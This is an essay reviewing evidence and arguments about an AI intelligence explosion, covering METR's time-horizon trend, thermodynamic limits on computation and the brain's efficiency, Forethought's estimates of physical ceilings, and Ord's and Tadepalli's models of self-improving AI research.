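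They do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially. Their rescaled estimates of ability nearly match the logarithms of METR's horizons. METR's straight-line assumption smooths over the flat stretch, so its chart tracks ability on the whole set of tasks better than it tracks task length. The chart is therefore good evidence that ability on these tasks has risen steadily. But ability, like strength at chess, has no natural unit, and converting it into hours makes a steady rise look exponential.

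The conversion between human time and difficulty matters most for forecasts, because the relation may not stay a straight line beyond the longest tasks now available, which take up to 30 hours. The horizon could jump without much gain in ability if week-long tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, or stall while systems keep improving at the same rate if they are far more difficult.

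### Test tasks and real work

Even a well-measured time horizon covers only one type of work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that the human testers were a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ systematically from real ones in that they need little judgement, rarely penalise mistakes and don't involve working with other people or AI systems. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed in length. In video understanding, however, the time a task took a person was a poor predictor of whether an AI would succeed.

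Naam compares the trend with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could complete research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to account for unclear or impossible requests. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview at the same success rate was four hours. Part of the gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length, because a specialist may finish a task in a tenth of the time that METR's testers would need.

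A constant gap would only delay the forecast. Even a hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or about two and a half years at 131 days per doubling. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. The evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. If that continues, the exponential will fit AI's performance on tests better than its performance at work. But four months is a short period, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves.

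METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. This is evidence against an early plateau on tasks that a computer can mark. The results were much weaker on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

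A plausible reason for the difference is that developers improve their systems through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer quickly. A chart of checkable tasks therefore shows progress in the kind of ability that current training improves most.

### Why seven years of data can't settle the long run

Seven years at one doubling every seven months gives 12 doublings, which is a respectable record and slightly more than in Sharov's genome series. But the forecast depends heavily on which part of the record one extends. Starting from 16-hour tasks, two more years of growth would bring AI to tasks of about five working weeks at the 196-day doubling time, 19 working weeks at 131 days, and more than two working years at 89 days. All three doubling times come from METR's data, and the projections hold only if growth stays exponential.

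We can infer little about a ceiling from the data either. The measurements are so uncertain that a horizon that has shown no sign of slowing could be at a third of its ceiling or a millionth of it.

More years of data would be of limited help, because the causes of growth can change, as they did for world population. Over the much shorter history of language models, developers have greatly increased spending and introduced training for reasoning. Spending cannot grow many times faster than the economy for long. If some of the recent speed-up came from shifting computing power into reinforcement learning, that contribution will end once reinforcement learning already uses most of the computing power. Neither limit would necessarily show up in the time horizons measured so far.

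Growth could also speed up. METR reviewed internal data at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was accelerating its own development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the results. On Anthropic's index of ability, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very uncertain about that estimate. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

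This study bears more directly on an intelligence explosion than the time-horizon curve does, because it tests for Good's feedback loop instead of inferring it from a trend. An explosion would require each round of better AI to raise the rate of progress again, so a single increase in speed is not enough. METR found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders cannot examine the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

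## The minimum energy of computation and the efficiency of the human brain

We can't tell from the time-horizon data where AI progress will level off. But physicists can calculate one limit on computing hardware without extrapolating from a trend, because a machine must release a minimum amount of heat when it erases information. If today's computers and the human brain use far more energy than this minimum, AI systems that design better hardware could get vastly more computation from the same power supply. If they are already close to it, more efficient hardware could contribute little to an intelligence explosion. The best-known argument about this began in 2021 between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jacob Cannell, and centered on how efficient the brain is.

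### Why erasing a bit releases heat

A bit needs a physical object with two distinguishable states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. The minimum heat follows in four steps:

1. Before the erasure, the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. It has two possible states, so by the formula S = k log W its entropy is k ln 2.
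2. Afterwards it is certainly 0. It has one possible state, and its entropy is zero.
3. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2.
4. Heat Q released into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

This is the Landauer limit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. With k = 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin and a room temperature of 300 kelvin, it is about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. One joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10^20 erasures. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy, which makes the limit almost a restatement of what temperature is.

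Ordinary logic erases bits all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. When it outputs 0, any of three pairs of inputs could have produced the result, so a machine that keeps only the output has lost information.

Landauer's formula assumes that a bit's two states are equally likely. The physicist David Wolpert explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that in the modern version, the minimum energy is kT times the fall in entropy, whatever the probabilities. The minimum energy needed to reset a bit that is 0 nine times in ten is therefore 0.47 times that for a bit equally likely to be 0 or 1.

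### Why real chips need more

Heat makes every part of a machine jitter, and this thermal noise can flip a bit. The chance that it carries a bit over an energy barrier of height E is roughly e^(−E/kT). If the barrier is n times the Landauer limit, this equals 2^(−n), so a barrier at the limit fails half the time. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second if a tenth of its transistors switch in each clock cycle. If noise had one chance to cause an error at each switch, a barrier 56 times the limit would allow more than 200 errors a second, and a barrier 100 times the limit would allow about one every 2,700 years.

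*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) therefore allows one or two orders of magnitude above the Landauer limit for reliability. (CMOS is the standard design for digital chips.) Charging wires takes much more energy. To send a signal, a chip charges a wire to its supply voltage V and loses about CV² of energy, where C is the wire's capacitance. Ho and colleagues infer that the H100 has roughly 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. At 0.7 volts, charging that length takes about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Smaller transistors have not helped much, because the capacitance of a given length of wire has hardly changed since 2007.

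The table converts their typical figures for modern chips into multiples of the limit.

| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Switching a logic gate | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit calculation | 1.5 × 10^-13 | 50 million |
| Sending a bit across the chip | 6 × 10^-13 | 200 million |
| Reading a bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

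A calculation also takes many switches. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. A 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many, because the simplest method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Control circuits add more. Ho and colleagues divide the number of transistors in the H100 by the number of 16-bit operations it performs per cycle and get about 148,000.

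The whole chip performs about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule, so each operation uses about 250 million times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. If a tenth of the transistors switch, each operation involves about 15,000 switches, and each switch uses about 17,000 times that minimum.

### The efficiency left in conventional chips

Ho and colleagues estimated how far engineers could reduce both factors while keeping the present kind of chip. They set a range for each quantity, such as 30 to 3,000 for the number of switches per 4-bit operation, 0.1 to 0.6 volts for the supply voltage, and 12.5 to 190 nanometres for the wire length. They then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and calculated the efficiency each time.

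The central estimate of the efficiency limit for conventional chips is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of a factor of five in either direction. Adjusted for precision, the central estimate is about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. At that efficiency, one 4-bit operation would still use about 74,000 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so conventional chips would stop improving long before they reached Landauer's limit.

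The energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips would achieve a 207-fold gain in about 21 years and reach the limit in the mid-2040s. If the trend has held since 2023, roughly a hundredfold gain remains in 2026. This limit comes from the physics of the devices rather than the bend in a growth curve, so estimating it does not depend on detecting a slowdown in noisy data.

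It does depend on what engineers can build. The estimate excludes optical wiring, analog circuits, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover energy instead of losing it as heat. Engineers have also overcome predicted obstacles. In the early 2000s, an industry roadmap projected that current leaking through transistors would soon account for most of a processor's power. A new transistor shape, the FinFET, cut the leakage by orders of magnitude, and by 2014 researchers estimated that leakage accounted for less than 2% of a processor's energy.

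### Half a million times the minimum, or close to it

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) argued that people could in principle build an AI far more efficient than a brain, partly by estimating that a brain uses roughly half a million times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires. Neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of their fibres before they can fire again. Yudkowsky contrasted this with ATP synthase, an enzyme that helps to power cells and may be close to perfectly efficient after more than 1.5 billion years of evolution.

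Jacob Cannell, whose background is in neural networks and GPU programming, reached the opposite conclusion in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) and directly disputed Yudkowsky's figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Cannell reasoned that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the practical limit, hardware could improve about a millionfold after AI had matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion could compress that progress into a short time. But if the brain is already near the limit, he argued, matching it will use up most of the available improvement, leaving little for a sudden takeoff.

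Cannell estimates the energy used by synapses, the junctions between neurons. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection, using a flow of ions. The number of ions varies randomly by about √N when the average is N, so a synapse can distinguish only about √N levels of signal. Eight-bit precision means 256 levels, which takes about 256², or 65,000, ions. Cannell puts the number at about 100,000. At about 0.1 electronvolts per ion (an electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules), one multiplication needs roughly 10^-15 joules, and all the brain's synapses together need 0.1 to 1 watt.

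Cannell treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a chain of segments about a nanometre long, each of which must use energy to pass on a bit. Reliable signalling then takes about 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre. At an average of 10 bits a second in each fibre, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts if the signals can be less reliable.

The two estimates add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts, and Cannell puts the brain's consumption at about 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit for its size, although by these figures it uses between 5 and 50 times the minimum.

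Yudkowsky's and Cannell's figures are easier to reconcile than the tone of the argument suggests. Moving a hundred thousand ions at 0.1 electronvolts each takes about half a million times the energy needed to erase one bit at body temperature. Both accept that the brain moves huge numbers of ions, but they disagree about whether a machine could do the same job with far fewer.

### Whether Cannell's numbers hold

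The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that none of these energy requirements follows from thermodynamics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can in principle recover most of the energy when it erases the bit, and only kT ln 2 has to become heat. Multiplication doesn't have to be analog either. A digital machine that multiplied two 8-bit numbers and erased all 16 bits would have to release only about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with the 6,000 that the post attributes to Cannell's analog method. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

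Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional irreversible computers, which are the kind people know how to build and include the brain. He agreed that he should have said "limits for conventional computation" every time. A claim about conventional computers is less secure than the laws of thermodynamics, which are about as secure as anything in physics, because it depends on engineers not inventing a different kind of computer.

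The physicist Steven Byrnes disputes his treatment of wires even for conventional computers. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Byrnes argues that the losses arise because transistors need a much higher voltage than wires do. A normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out clearly from the noise on a wire. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and since the loss grows with the square of the voltage, their wires use roughly a million times more energy than necessary.

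Engineers could avoid this waste by putting a tiny voltage converter beside every transistor or by inventing switches that work at a millivolt. Byrnes knows of laboratory demonstrations but is "not particularly holding [his] breath" for commercial versions.

Byrnes's account also explains why Cannell's figure matched real chips. The formula CV² gives 98 femtojoules per millimetre, almost exactly Cannell's 100, for a supply of 0.7 volts and the capacitance that Ho and colleagues report, 2 picofarads per centimetre. The match results from the voltage that transistors happen to need, so it is not evidence of a basic law about wires.

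In April 2023 another LessWrong user offered a prize for checking Cannell's technical claims. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) awarded $150 each to Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and spxtr. One entry calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable carrying data at its theoretical maximum rate would lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, nearly 200 times less than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as the lowest possible value. This example refutes the supposed law, but it doesn't show that chips can do much better, because nobody could wire a chip with coaxial cable.

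The judge, a self-described layman, gave the prizes for new and substantial technical arguments, not for proving Cannell wrong. He had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, but the contest persuaded him that the model of wires as chains of segments was probably invalid. He still found many of the points about design trade-offs sensible.

The estimate for synapses has held up better. Erdil and two co-authors published the study of chip limits several months after the contest. Its central estimate corresponds to about 8.5 × 10^-16 joules for an 8-bit operation, very close to the 10^-15 joules that Cannell calculated by a different method. Cannell's minimum for a multiplication is therefore plausible for conventional hardware.

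The brain does not reach that minimum, however. It uses 10 watts for multiplications that Cannell estimates need between 0.1 and 1 watt. If one synaptic signal is equivalent to one 8-bit multiplication, the best conventional chip could be 10 to 100 times as efficient as the brain. This comparison somewhat favours the chip, because Ho and colleagues count mainly the wires inside the arithmetic circuits. A real chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, whereas a synapse stores the strength of its connection locally.

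Precision is the least certain part of the estimate. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of ions needed to a quarter, so a 5-bit synapse needs a sixty-fourth as many as an 8-bit one. Cannell cites measurements averaging about 5 bits in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, but argues that the most precise synapses use most of the energy. If he is wrong about that, the brain is further from the limit than he thinks.

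The Landauer limit allows a brain running on 20 watts at most about 10^22 erasures a second. In 2020, before the dispute began, the physicists Riedel and Wolpert both accepted this as a rough upper bound and expected the true number to be much lower. Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain was anywhere near the limit. He pointed out that most of what happens in the brain, such as the upkeep of cells, produces heat without computing anything, and that the nerves that signal a leg to kick use far more energy than the limit requires for such a simple message.

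Wolpert agreed about neurons but noted that evolution can do much better. Ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, come within about two orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. He also thinks the brain's heavy energy use suggests that evolution has strongly optimised it, though he added that scientists are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes. Both men compared the brain with the Landauer limit itself, so their views are evidence against Cannell's claim as originally worded but don't settle the narrower one.

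On present evidence, Yudkowsky's factor of half a million is a fair comparison with the energy needed to erase a single bit, but it greatly overstates how much conventional hardware could improve on the brain's efficiency. The possible improvement is more likely one or two orders of magnitude.

### Whether reversible computing escapes the limit

A larger improvement would require machines that avoid erasing bits. A reversible logic gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. For example, a gate can take two bits, a and b, and output a together with a second bit that is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. The outputs determine b, so the gate erases nothing and the Landauer limit does not apply to it.

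A long calculation fills the memory with intermediate results. Wolpert argues that reusing the machine requires erasing everything it stored, which cancels the energy savings. Riedel disagrees. Charles Bennett, a pioneer of the field, showed how a machine can copy out its answer and then run the calculation backwards, which makes the memory that held the intermediate results blank again without erasing it. According to Riedel, this makes a large computation perhaps two or three times slower. Only the input and the answer remain to be erased, and in most interesting computations they are far smaller than the intermediate results.

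Suppose a calculation has 10^10 bits of input and output and would normally erase 10^20 bits. At the Landauer limit, the ordinary method releases 0.29 joules of heat and the reversible method about 3 × 10^-11 joules. Bennett's method seems to answer Wolpert's objection for problems of this kind, though not for tasks that take in large amounts of new data and do little computation on each piece.

The limit still applies to acquiring new information. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) derive a minimum energy, on the scale of Landauer's limit, for learning something new about the environment. This minimum holds only if we count the energy used over a complete cycle, including the preparation of blank memory. A machine with a fixed amount of memory has to erase old contents to store new ones. If someone outside the system supplies fresh memory and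 we leave out the energy used to prepare it, the machine can appear to beat the limit by any margin.

In principle, therefore, reversible computing eliminates most of the energy needed for thinking, but not the energy needed for learning. It would bring little benefit to today's chips because, as Riedel notes, a computer that loses thousands of kT in each operation gains almost nothing from saving the last kT ln 2. Engineers would first have to stop the much larger losses in transistors and wires by charging them gradually and recovering the energy afterwards. Gradual charging is slow, and Ho and colleagues say it would require a substantial redesign of the hardware. Cannell wrote in 2023 that hardly anyone was working on the problem, which is a good reason not to expect reversible computers soon. But AI systems much better than people at engineering might still be able to build them.

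### Whether efficiency per joule restricts intelligence

The brain had to fit inside a skull and run on food, but an AI company's hardware has neither constraint. One commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* objected that even if Cannell's physics were right, a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory, leaving 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement. That range is too generous, since all of civilisation uses only about a trillion times the power of a 20-watt brain. But a one-gigawatt power station alone supplies 50 million times the brain's power, which is still an enormous increase.

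Electricity is also cheap compared with skilled labour. An artificial brain that used a kilowatt, 50 times as much as a biological one, would cost less than $900 a year to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues make a similar calculation for the H100. The chip cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of power for it cost about $3,000. Electricity was not the main cost of computing then, but if chips become much cheaper while energy prices stay the same, it will eventually limit how far that cost can fall.

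More power does not automatically produce a faster mind. Cannell calculated that a graphics chip of 2021 could do roughly as much arithmetic as a brain but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store one. A thousand chips would hold one artificial brain and could run a thousand copies of it at human speed, but not one copy a thousand times faster. A thousand extra researchers would still greatly help Good's loop, except where each step of a project has to wait for the one before.

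Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running a million times faster than the brain would use a million times the power, or about 10 megawatts. That much electricity costs about $1,000 an hour, which is little for a machine that does a million hours of thinking in that time. Heat is the harder problem, because a machine packed into the volume of a brain would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Spreading it out to cool it would make its signals travel further.

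Cannell's argument is strongest against the scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code during training and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on the same hardware. An AI that needs more chips has to wait for factories to make them. In 2023 Cannell pointed out that Nvidia did not yet produce a million high-end chips a year, and that even a tenfold increase would take time. He still expected continuous but transformative progress, roughly along the curve that Roodman fitted to world output, with a singularity in about 2048.

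Whether an AI could suddenly improve itself depends on its algorithms as well as its hardware. An AI that finds a better algorithm needs fewer operations for the same task, so it uses less energy in total even if the energy per operation stays the same. Cannell thinks the brain's algorithms are also fairly efficient, and he cites his earlier predictions about neural networks as evidence. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware.

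Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, puts the two kinds of improvement into one inequality. If P is a system's power use and I its measured intelligence, then

P/I ≥ F × kT ln 2/(ατ)

Here τ is the time the system takes, F is the factor by which the hardware exceeds the Landauer minimum, and α is the most intelligence that one irreversible operation can yield. Better chips lower F, which cannot fall below 1. Better algorithms raise α, and thermodynamics gives no numerical upper limit for it. Perrier also has to assume that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations, and says it is unclear how generally this holds.

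Researchers have not agreed on a unit for I either. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lists five recent proposals for relating intelligence to energy or information. These use quantities as different as learned structure, control over future events and goal-directed work. Takahashi and Hayashi say that the values of their two measures depend on the chosen benchmark. Until researchers agree on a unit, converting a limit on operations per joule into a limit on intelligence requires assuming how many operations a given ability takes.

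## How far AI could progress before physical limits stop it

Energy per operation is only one of the limits on AI, because companies can also write better software and build more chips. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the organisation describes as a rough research note, splits Good's loop into three, in which AI improves its own software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. It estimates how far each could go. Like Good's, its argument rests on a mechanism, so it would still hold if the long data series on genomes, cosmic milestones and the price of computing turned out to be worthless.

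Forethought measures progress in effective compute, which counts a tenfold gain in software efficiency as equal to ten times as many chips.

| Source of progress | Orders of magnitude left | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | about 6 | 18 |
| More chips, powered from Earth | about 5 | 23 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | 9 more | 32 |

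### How Forethought reached its estimates

The software estimate compares how much calculation a person and a machine need in order to learn. Forethought puts a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 calculations, or about 30 years for a brain doing 10^15 a second. In early 2025, Forethought assumed that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 10^29, supposing that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the trained model gets as much out of each calculation as a brain does, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which gives an estimate of five orders of magnitude. Kurzweil's figure of 10^16 calculations a second for the brain would reduce the estimate to four.

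The other seven orders of magnitude come from supposed improvements on the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and they have to share knowledge through language. Evolution also searched blindly and had to build with living cells. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put the possible gain at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, and Forethought took the midpoint.

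This number is the weakest in the calculation. In a comment on the paper, one of its two authors explained that they interviewed people about possible improvements, asked them to guess how large each would be, and had others review the results. The commenter called these estimates "especially speculative" and accepted that the range should be much wider. Nobody has built a machine that learns a broad range of skills more efficiently than a brain, so the guesses can't be checked. Even without them, software still has about five orders of magnitude left.

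For chips, Forethought starts from the Landauer limit, which allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. A calculation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The best possible machine could then do 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10^13. Conventional chips could provide about two of those orders of magnitude, according to the study by Ho and colleagues.

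Forethought's limit assumes ten erasures per calculation, which is very few. An 8-bit multiplier needs about 1,200 transistors, or about 300 four-transistor gates. If every gate erased one bit, the limit would fall by a factor of 30. If each erasure also took 100 times the minimum energy for reliability, only about three orders of magnitude of improvement in energy efficiency would remain. Reaching Forethought's limit would then take circuits that recover their energy, and fully reversible circuits could exceed it. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a larger gap between current hardware and the limit. It puts the Landauer limit about six orders of magnitude above the brain, and the brain 1.5 to 3.5 orders above current AI hardware in sustained use. But it compares whole calculations on the chips with single-bit operations at the limit, which overstates the gap by at least a factor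 of ten.

Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on energy supply. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity at the time of the calculation. Forethought assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. Together these give a factor of 300,000, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

The factor of 3,000 is extreme, because multiplying the 19 terawatts that civilisation uses by that much gives 57,000 terawatts, nearly half the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Solar panels would have to cover much of the planet, including the oceans, and turn most of the light into electricity, so this is perhaps the least realistic part of the estimate in practice. But capturing only a tenth as much energy would lower the total by just one order of magnitude. This part of the estimate is also the most secure as a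 physical limit, because we know how much energy the Sun supplies far better than we know how efficient software can become.

### An S-curve with an explosion inside it

A factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, so 12 orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings. How long they would take depends on the growth rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of recent progress in software efficiency into a rate equivalent to one doubling every nine months. The table compares that rate with two faster ones.

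| Limit | Doublings | One every nine months | One every three months | One every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 40 | 30 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| Software and chip design | 60 | 45 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| All three, with power from Earth | 76 | 57 years | 19 years | 6.4 years |
| All three, with the Sun's whole output | 106 | 80 years | 27 years | 8.9 years |

One doubling every nine months would continue the recent pace of software progress for decades, which is not an explosion. Doubling every month would require the growth rate to rise ninefold. In both cases, the full path is an S-curve. On a logistic curve with a ceiling 10^12 times the starting level, or about 40 doublings, growth falls 10% short of an exponential only after 11 of the 12 orders of magnitude, so about the first 36 doublings would look exponential.

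Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits, and Davidson and Houlden expect far less progress than the table allows. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

### Why a singularity needs ever shorter generations

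Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date because its doubling times add up to a finite total. Under Ord's equation, dA/dt = A log A, the doubling times also shrink, but too slowly for their total to be finite. With natural logarithms, growth from 2^n to 2^(n+1) takes ln(1 + 1/n) units of time, which is 0.69 from 2 to 4, 0.41 from 4 to 8, and 0.29 from 8 to 16. Growth from 2 to 2^N takes ln N units, which has no upper limit as N increases, so A never becomes infinite. It reaches 2^1,000 after 6.9 units and 2^1,000,000 after 13.8.

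This equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because they learn a little from each other's work. But small changes to the equation would change the kind of growth it produces. Replacing A log A with A^1.001 would again lead to a singularity, while a slight difficulty in coordinating more researchers could make growth slower than A log A implies.

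Ord's more important result comes from treating improvement as a series of rounds rather than a continuous process. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, and the first takes 12 months to build. The table gives the month in which each generation is ready if the generation time stays at 12 months, if it halves every round, and if it halves but cannot fall below one month.

| Generation | Ability | Always 12 months | Halving | Halving, with a one-month floor |
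|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 | 18 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 36 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 16 | 48 | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 60 | 23.25 | 23.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 23.98 | 28.5 |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 480 | just under 24 | 58.5 |

If every generation takes the same time, there can be no singularity, because only a finite number of generations fit in before any date and each adds a finite amount, however large. For example, if ability started at 2 and each yearly generation squared it, ability would pass four billion after five years but still be finite. If instead the first generation took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into 24 months, and even a gain of one unit per generation would produce a singularity.

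Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times that add up to a finite total and ability that grows without limit. Generation times can approach zero and still have an infinite total, as they do if each takes 12 months divided by the generation number (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on). In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a sequence with a finite total. If AI researchers run on the computers they are improving, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with a singularity after four years.

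No real industry could follow the halving column for long, because its fortieth generation would take less than a ten-thousandth of a second to design, train and test. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that people or machines could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to print chips can take decades. The faster changes affect only a small part of the system, so Ord expects their gains to run out soon if nothing else improves.

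He considers a path like the one in the last column plausible. On that path, growth starts at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as AI shortens the loop, becomes a much faster exponential when the loop can get no shorter, and finally flattens. Chips, algorithms and training data have ceilings, and he points out that even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

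Even without a singularity, therefore, progress could be extremely fast. With the one-month floor on generation time, ability still rises a trillionfold in under five years. In the sequence where ability squares every year, the same rise would take six years, with no shortening of the generation time. Companies can nevertheless measure generation time, and Ord suggests that governments might require AI developers to report it.

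### Two conditions for a software explosion

Neither Forethought's ceilings nor Ord's mathematics can tell us how much each round of research will add. Tadepalli tries to estimate this from recent data, for an explosion driven by software alone, with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In this model research consists of many tasks that depend on each other, and AI can do some of them. An explosion requires two conditions:

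- **Efficiency:** each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the research work that AI can do on the same chips.
- **Capability:** each doubling must also shrink the share of tasks that only people can do, fast enough to more than double the research that would be possible with unlimited AI labour.

If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that people still have to do slow down everything else. If only capability improves quickly, AI can do more kinds of work, but with a fixed stock of chips, the supply of AI labour grows too slowly to do it all.

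By Tadepalli's central estimates, efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. That is 1.07 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research, just above the threshold of one. The central estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. It combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people, and implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans.

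Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. It is more informative to see how the result varies with efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this growth differ greatly. One implies gains of about 9% a year that do not depend on the scale of the system, while another, based on the falling price of running AI models, implies more than a threefold gain.

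The capability estimate is also less certain than it looks, because it takes the time-horizon trend since 2023, measured on tasks that a computer can mark, and applies it to all AI research, including work that requires judgement. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could be one of the biggest obstacles. Still, a few more years of measurement could test these claims. The language-model data behind them go back only to 2012, and a longer history of complexity would not make them more precise.

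### Faster thinking and greater intelligence

More efficient software gives a company more AI researchers, or faster ones, without necessarily making any of them more intelligent. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a faster computer runs a simulated world and the simulated people in it at a thousand times the speed, the people notice nothing, and outsiders see them make the same decisions sooner. If only the people speed up, they have longer to think about each observation and should make better decisions, but they receive less new information per hour of thought.

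Some problems also have a best possible answer. No amount of intelligence can beat perfect play at noughts and crosses. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although calculating it is infeasible. Hutter uses a measure of intelligence that scores how well an agent achieves its goals across a vast range of environments, from 0 to 1. If a score I rises steadily to 1, then 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity, but nothing dramatic has to happen at that moment. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizon, which would become infinite if an AI never failed at the kinds of task METR tests, even if the AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

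Hutter doubts that humans are close to the upper limit of intelligence, though he cannot rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and he sees no good reason why intelligence should reach its limit just above the human level.

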